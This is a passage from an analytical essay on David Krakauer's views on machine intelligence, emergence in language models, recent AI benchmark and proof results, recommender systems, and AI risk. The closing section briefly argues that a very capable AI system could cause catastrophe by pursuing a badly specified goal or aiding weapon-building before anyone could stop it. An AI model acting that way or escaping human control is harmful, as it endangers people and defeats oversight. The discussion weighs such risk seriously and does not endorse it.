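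One of the paper's arguments is weak. It cites researchers at Anthropic who found "massive complexity" behind even simple responses, and who thought only an enormous causal graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. But a neuroscientist who recorded every cell active while a person adds two numbers would probably need an enormous graph too. The paper compares the model's internal mechanisms with human reasoning as people explain it to one another, which makes human reasoning look simpler than it is.

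### Hinton, the survey and the *Nature* commentary

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, takes a very different view. In a 2024 lecture that Krakauer and colleagues quote, Hinton said that big digital systems probably acquire knowledge far better than brains do and could soon become much more intelligent than people. He mentions knowledge and intelligence together, as if they increased together. Krakauer separates them, because an encyclopedia holds a lot of knowledge but solves no problems, and a person who knows little may solve one with a single good idea. He and Hinton could therefore agree about everything language models can do and still disagree about whether the models are intelligent.

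The 2025 paper criticized the survey by Berti and colleagues for overlooking the point about simpler descriptions, and said that most of the roughly 100 papers the survey covered equated emergence with a sudden improvement. The revised survey still reviews abilities that are emergent in Wei's broader sense, but it adopts the 2025 paper's standard and considers an ability most convincingly emergent when a compressed internal mechanism explains it. Most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested against that standard.

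The revised survey also describes some of the best evidence against the sceptics. Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how language models continue abstract patterns such as ABA, in which the first and last words are the same. Some components in the early layers replace the words with abstract variables. Others in the middle layers use those variables to continue the pattern, and later ones turn the result back into a word. A simple decoder could identify the variables with more than 98% accuracy, even on words it had not seen. The researchers found the same mechanism in three families of models, and also on letter and word analogies. Four older GPT-2 models lacked a robust version of the first stage and did poorly.

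This is a compact internal structure that helps with several tasks, including analogy. It comes close to meeting the 2025 paper's criteria for an emergent capability. It is still far from emergent intelligence, because the tasks were small puzzles and the definition requires a broad range of problems.

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. As Erika Johnson explains in a University of California article, they require AGI to have competence in many fields and real skill within them, but not perfection, a body or a humanlike design. They also deny that efficiency is a defining quality of intelligence. In a passage that a reader quotes on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they point out that a chess master who took ten years to master the game is as good as one who took one year.

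Chen's group and Krakauer's disagree mainly about efficiency. Both say that a calculator is not intelligent. But if a machine could do almost everything that people do, using vast resources and no economy of ideas, Chen's group would call it generally intelligent and Krakauer's would not. Ordinary usage supports each of them to some extent. People call a slow, thorough thinker intelligent, but they also admire a simple solution more than an exhaustive search. Another critique, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that the commentary switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two terms meant the same thing.

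### Unfamiliar games and a five-page proof

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of Krakauer's idea of intelligence because it measures how efficiently a system learns. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) notes that every frontier system tested at launch scored below 1%.

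According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model in Buntz's headline scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. A harness is the software that controls a model's tools and memory. The standard harness treats every company's models alike and carries forward notes that the model selects. The other harness uses OpenAI's memory management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for declaring the "AGI era" based on the higher score. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra qualifies, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more open-ended.

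Astra's method of play is more relevant to Krakauer's argument than its score. With OpenAI's harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI. Astra also invented a compact notation for its notes. One line recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, whether the player was carrying anything, and which way the player was facing.

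In terms of experience, this is doing more with less. It is also evidence against the 2022 paper's expectation that people would do best where knowledge is scarce and causal mechanisms are strong, as they are in these games. But Astra did more with more in terms of cost. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The first figure is the price of a whole test and the second covers only the energy for a single game, but the gap is so large that it would probably remain in a fair comparison.

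The second test comes from mathematics. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by an internal Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. For decades, mathematicians asked a similar question about infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, in which lengths and angles are defined. They wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on such a space must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that does not.

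The paper is five pages long. Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) contrasts that length with a century of research. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed the computer-checkable version with three separate proof checkers. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since published a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

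A short proof that one person can explain to another resembles the compact, easily shared solutions that Krakauer considers a mark of intelligence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis the month before was messier. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who found it with Claude, said the work produced more than 250,000 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Alpöge also admitted to presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it. But the length of a proof is a poor guide to how its author found it. A machine might discard millions of pages before producing five good ones, and human mathematicians also discard many pages.

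Both results are strong evidence of generalization. Astra had to learn each game's rules as it played, although OpenAI may have trained it on similar games, and Claude had no earlier proof to copy. Astra's notation is evidence of compression in its written notes, but the compression condition concerns representations inside the network. The results do not test scaling, criticality or novel bases, because they show what the models produced and not how their networks were organized. They also do not show that the models solved the problems efficiently, which emergent intelligence requires.

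The 2025 paper ends by calling intelligence "only incidentally a matter of capability", so no performance alone could refute it. More findings like Yang's on a much wider range of problems could count against it, as could a large fall in the energy that models use. But the sceptics treat behaviour unevenly. They counted BERT's failure on the altered questions as evidence against understanding, yet by their standard Astra's success on new games cannot establish intelligence. They are also stricter with machines than people are with one another, since people recognized intelligence in others long before anyone could study a working brain.

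The philosopher Tim Maudlin defended this double standard in the discussion on Daily Nous. He argued that people have good reason to infer intelligence from another person's behaviour, because they know that others have brains like their own. They have less reason to infer it from a machine's behaviour, because a large enough look-up table could hold a good answer to every possible question without being intelligent.

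Maudlin is right that output alone does not prove intelligence. But a language model is far smaller than the table, which would have to be larger than the visible universe. A model of limited size that succeeds on enough varied and unfamiliar problems must be exploiting regularities in them, which is a form of compression. Maudlin answers that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Performance on new problems is therefore indirect evidence of the internal structure that Krakauer and colleagues want to see, though it cannot show how simple that structure is. By the definition Krakauer gave Harris in 2016, Astra's play was already intelligent, because it solved the games far more efficiently than chance.

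## Interviews and essays on AI risk, free choice and the future of science

Superintelligence worries Krakauer less than phone apps do, partly because he doubts machine intelligence but mainly because he has thought the danger is far off. In Nautilus' *Ingenious* (2015), an unscripted interview published in April, a few months before he became SFI's president, he was asked whether very smart machines might come to dominate people. He described a "doom and gloom" story in which machines see people as rivals for energy and turn them into batteries. He said it might be true, but was "so far away that it's not that interesting to me".

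Krakauer called the nearer problem "App I", for app intelligence, and said that because of it "the lake of free will has become a pond". People already let apps pick their books, films and restaurants, and he thought they gave up a little free will each time.

In a September 2016 Nautilus essay, he made the same contrast more sharply. He feared "an aggressive App, imperfect and partial, that diminishes autonomy", not HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. One such app would be a health tracker that decides what its owner will order from a menu. He thought the dream of a fully autonomous AI had kept people from noticing how gradually AI arrives. In his view, the deep question was how people would come to terms with already being part machine.

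Harris published his unscripted interview with Krakauer that November. They had probably recorded it before September, because Krakauer promised listeners a new SFI website by that month. Krakauer said he had been "somewhat frustrated by all of the singularity debate", which is about a supposed point after which AI advances too fast for people to follow. He wanted people to discuss the competitive artifacts they were already using.

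Krakauer was right about the order of events, since recommender systems and chatbots became part of daily life while superintelligence was still a forecast. He also implied that debate about the distant danger was crowding out debate about the nearer one, but his only evidence was his impression of the technology world. He did not show that people who worry about superintelligence would otherwise worry about existing technologies such as GPS.

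### The voting app

Krakauer's favourite example was an imaginary "Voter App" that would tell users how to vote after they entered their income, home town, preferences and ideals. In 2015 he said that such an app would clearly improve on voters who choose a candidate by hairdo, and in 2016 that it would know better than its users ever could. He still objected that free will is "only as good as its empirical execution", and that people who never exercise their judgment have lost something even if their votes improve.

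Krakauer was surprised in 2015 that nobody had built the app he imagined. A similar tool, Germany's public website Wahl-O-Mat, had existed since 2002. It compares a user's answers on policy questions with the parties' positions. Users can see where they agree with each party and use that to make their own judgment, whereas Krakauer's app would give them only a name.

He also told Harris that recommendations from Netflix and Amazon were "contracting the volume of my free choice". Suppose a service has 5,000 films and shows each customer 40 of them on the first screen. A customer who never looks further chooses from only those 40, even though the other 4,960 are still available.

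Harris did not see this as a loss of freedom, because the software offers people things they are likely to prefer to a random selection. Twenty years earlier, they had wandered the aisles of a bookshop or video store and picked whatever caught their eye, largely by chance. But he saw a danger that people would read and hear only what they already agreed with.

Krakauer replied that Western men, for example, dress almost alike because manufacturers find it efficient to offer them a narrow range of textures and colours. Anyone can refuse, he said, but few do. He feared that people would become a "clone species" in reasoning as well as dress, and called this his own dystopian singularity.

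Harris rightly saw an important difference between the two cases. A clothing company that offers only grey and navy never makes the orange suit, whereas viewers can still search for a film service's other films. Recommendations can even widen people's choices. Krakauer himself called Amazon a "godsend" for readers in remote places, and said that most old bookshops had terrible taste.

Krakauer gave a better answer when he said he had little nostalgia for the past and that people should compare what recommender systems do with the freedom the same technology could give them. Companies narrow the choice for economic reasons, he argued, and their algorithms treat unpredictable people as a nuisance. Harris's objection does not address this, because people can enjoy every recommendation and still be steered by a company that profits from their choices. The owner of a voting app could shift its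 advice to millions of people at once, and each might still feel well advised.

But this complaint is about who controls the app. If voters could inspect it and change its settings, most of the complaint would no longer apply, and Krakauer would have to rely on the claim that people who stop making small decisions get worse at making large ones. That claim resembles his argument that losing the ability to read maps weakens other kinds of reasoning, and it needs to be tested with the same kind of experiment.

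In 2016 he also predicted that people would hand over more and more decisions during the next decade, until only "a tiny particle of freedom" remained. That decade is now over, and the phrase looks like an exaggeration, although nobody can check the prediction properly because he named no measure of freedom.

### Prediction without understanding

In April 2020 Krakauer published "At the limits of thought", an essay about science, in the online magazine Aeon. He saw a "schism" opening between the human mind, which produces theories and explanations, and machines that predict extremely well by methods nobody can follow. Mind Matters' *Will Ideas or Algorithms Rule Science Tomorrow?* quotes the essay's central passages.

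Telescopes, lenses and mathematical models deepened people's natural understanding, according to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of the essay, and scientists using them did not have to choose between understanding and prediction. Krakauer thought the link between the two had broken as scientists moved from studying atoms, light and forces to cells, brains, markets and climates. In genomics, for example, a study may record hundreds of parameters, such as the patient, the type of cell and the location of a gene, and link a disease to thousands of factors that might matter. The resulting prediction is often right, but it is nearly impossible to work out how the model reached it. He called this kind of machine intelligence "sometimes actively hostile to reason".

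Krakauer wanted scientists to keep using the machines. He wrote that the most successful knowledge would "harmonise" the human wish to understand with the machines' obscure output, and that the challenge of the century was to integrate complexity science with machine learning. He ended with an image from Jorge Luis Borges, in which a god, a dream and a madman repeat the same obscure statement. The god stood for the universe, the dream for the desire to understand, and the madman for the machines. The image is memorable but gives little help to a scientist who must choose between an accurate model and an intelligible one.

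Scientists may not have to choose between prediction and understanding. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner accept that neural networks are hard to understand, but argue that neuroscientists face no fundamental trade-off between the two. One reason to agree is that scientists can study a network as well as use it as an instrument. They can switch off any part of it and repeat an experiment thousands of times, which they cannot do with a living brain. Yang's team, which found abstract variables inside language models, partly reconstructed how the models reached their answers, though only on small puzzles.

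AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a better example for Krakauer. Noema's *The Death Of The Scientist* points out that it predicts a protein's structure without explaining the physics or the path by which the protein folds. It works well for proteins made from the 20 or so amino acids used by life on Earth, but using it to study proteins made from the hundreds of amino acids found in meteorites would require data that do not exist.

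Krakauer wrote in 2020 that understanding might satisfy curiosity while prediction satisfies desires. This understates the value of understanding, because people who know why something happens can sometimes predict what will happen where they have no data. A good physical theory of protein folding, for example, might cover proteins that no one has data on.

### Chess, marathons and mechanical watches

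By November 2026, when Nautilus published "Science After Super Intelligence", Krakauer was willing to suppose that machines would soon solve all of science's practical problems. He and Christopher Kempes compared this to a visit from aliens who already know everything that human scientists hope to discover. People would have to learn to communicate with the aliens and then learn what they know, which might take generations. Some alien knowledge might not overlap with human knowledge, and people would have to debate what the differences meant. There might even be more interesting work to do than before.

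This was a prepared essay, and it relies on three comparisons:

- **Chess.** Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and twenty years later AlphaZero taught itself in nine hours to play better than any human ever will. Yet more people play chess than ever before, and Chess.com has passed 150 million members.
- **The marathon.** Sebastian Sawe ran the London Marathon in 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds. The fastest car would need about a tenth of that time, but nobody thinks this makes the race pointless.
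- **Mechanical watches.** Seiko introduced a far more accurate quartz watch in 1969 and nearly drove mechanical watches to extinction. The Swiss industry recovered by making ever more intricate ones.

Krakauer and Kempes conclude that people keep valuing an activity after machines become better at it than they are. They write that technology is largely about doing a task as well as possible, whereas science is often about understanding.

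This is a good answer for a scientist who wonders whether the work would still be worth doing, but it is less helpful to anyone waiting for the results. A game of chess has value because particular people play it, whereas a vaccine is worth having whoever discovers it. If a machine found a safe and effective cancer drug, a hospital could hardly justify withholding it so that human scientists could work out the mechanism first.

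Krakauer and Kempes accept that usefulness is a good reason to invest in science, but call it "shaky ground for a deep philosophy" about what science means. They may be right about the meaning, but governments and companies pay for laboratories largely because they want the results. The essay's own examples suggest that if that reason disappeared, science could survive as Swiss watchmaking did, but employ far fewer people. The quartz watch "decimated" the Swiss industry, which later recovered, and some of the most admired mechanisms in today's wristwatches serve only to show off the watchmaker's skill.

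The essay also opens with a line from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* about the searchings of the mind that remain when the world has granted all it can. The novel is an awkward choice for an optimistic argument. After Clarke's aliens arrive, people mostly lose the will to do basic research, because the aliens have probably already found the answers.

The passage on chess shows a change in Krakauer's thinking. In 2016 he told Harris that AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a champion at Go, was opaque and replaced people's ability to reason about the game. In that year's essay he called complementary tools "teachers and coaches" and competitive ones "serfs". Ten years later, he and Kempes describe chess engines as "coaches rather than replacements" and say that grandmasters play better because of them. The later view seems right. It also supports judging how a tool is used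 rather than the tool itself, because a player learns from studying with an engine but not from secretly copying its moves during a game.

Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* uses chess to raise the harder question of whether scientists should give AI the same authority that players give the best chess engines. Players trust these engines, even though people often cannot fully understand their moves, because the engines are unquestionably better.

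Anyone can see who won a chess game, and a proof checker can now confirm a formal proof before anyone has grasped its main idea. Other sciences often lack such a check. People have to act on a forecast of the climate in 2080, or of a drug's effects over thirty years, before it can be fully tested. If scientists understand the reasoning behind the forecast, they have some chance of finding a mistake in time. This is a stronger defence of human science than the comparison with chess, because it applies where results matter most.

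It works only if people can understand what the machines discover, and Krakauer once doubted that people always could. In 2015 he compared the brain to hardware about 100,000 years old that runs string theory. He believed that culture would eventually become too complicated to "run on our brains", and wondered whether it would then stop or become independent of people. If he was right, generations of study might not be enough to learn what the aliens know.

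### Nearer harms and larger ones

Harris's second objection was about survival. He asked whether this century was more crucial than others, and Krakauer answered that the invention of writing might have been a greater event than anything in the twentieth century. Harris replied that writing gave nobody the power to destroy the species, and mentioned biological terrorism and other technologies that could escape control. Krakauer said that much of this was "quantitative, not qualitative". He said gunpowder had mattered enormously in its day, and so had the machine gun when it was used against cavalry in the First World War.

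This is a poor answer. The survivors of the First World War could rebuild and learn from it, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. The answer is also at odds with values Krakauer expressed later in the interview, when he agreed that "delicate, rare things should be preserved", with Bach and Emily Dickinson among his examples, and said that people have an obligation to populate the universe.

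He still put the nearer harm first in a podcast interview of 23 September 2025. According to the description of The Generalist's *Maintaining Human Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), he sees LLMs as a more immediate threat than the existential risks people usually discuss, because they erode people's mental abilities through "addictive, low-quality information". "More immediate" means sooner, not necessarily worse. The mechanism also differs from the one in his earlier examples, such as GPS, which weakens drivers' navigation skills by doing the work for them. Here the harm comes from consuming bad information. The trials with students and doctors tested the effect of having a tool do the work, so they are not evidence that bad information erodes mental abilities.

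How much effort a danger deserves depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be and how long it takes to prepare for. The fact that one harm is near does not make another unlikely. A town that floods every spring may also lie on an earthquake fault, and its council would be foolish to wait for an earthquake before strengthening the school.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, and that people cannot always leave the resulting problems for future AI systems to solve. It points to the speed of progress since 2019, when the best language models were barely coherent. In early 2023 the best models did little better than random guessing on science questions that require a lot of reasoning, but about two years later they outscored experts with doctorates. In 2026 AI systems mastered unfamiliar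 games and settled famous problems in mathematics.

The strongest case for taking catastrophe seriously is that a very capable system could do enormous damage by pursuing a goal that its developers had specified badly, or by helping someone build a weapon, if nobody could stop it in time. It wouldn't have to resent people or want their energy. Krakauer's view that language models have not been shown to be intelligent doesn't answer this argument, because the danger comes from what a system can do. A chess engine beats grandmasters without being intelligent in his sense, and he expects language models to outdo people at many tasks.

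The likelihood of such a catastrophe is open to doubt. A system that can prove theorems may be far from able to take control of anything, and developers may find ways to keep it in check. But even a low probability matters, because with about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, not counting future generations.

Neither of Krakauer's early replies answers this argument. "So far away" was a reasonable judgment in 2015 but is much weaker now, and in saying "quantitative, not qualitative" he overlooks that extinction is permanent. In the 2026 essay, he and Kempes suppose that superintelligence arrives, but they compare it to aliens who would let people study them for generations. The comparison assumes that superintelligence would be harmless, which is the point in dispute.

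His concern about dependence could even strengthen the case. People who have stopped checking a machine's work are less likely to notice when a powerful one goes wrong, and less able to manage without it if they have to switch it off.
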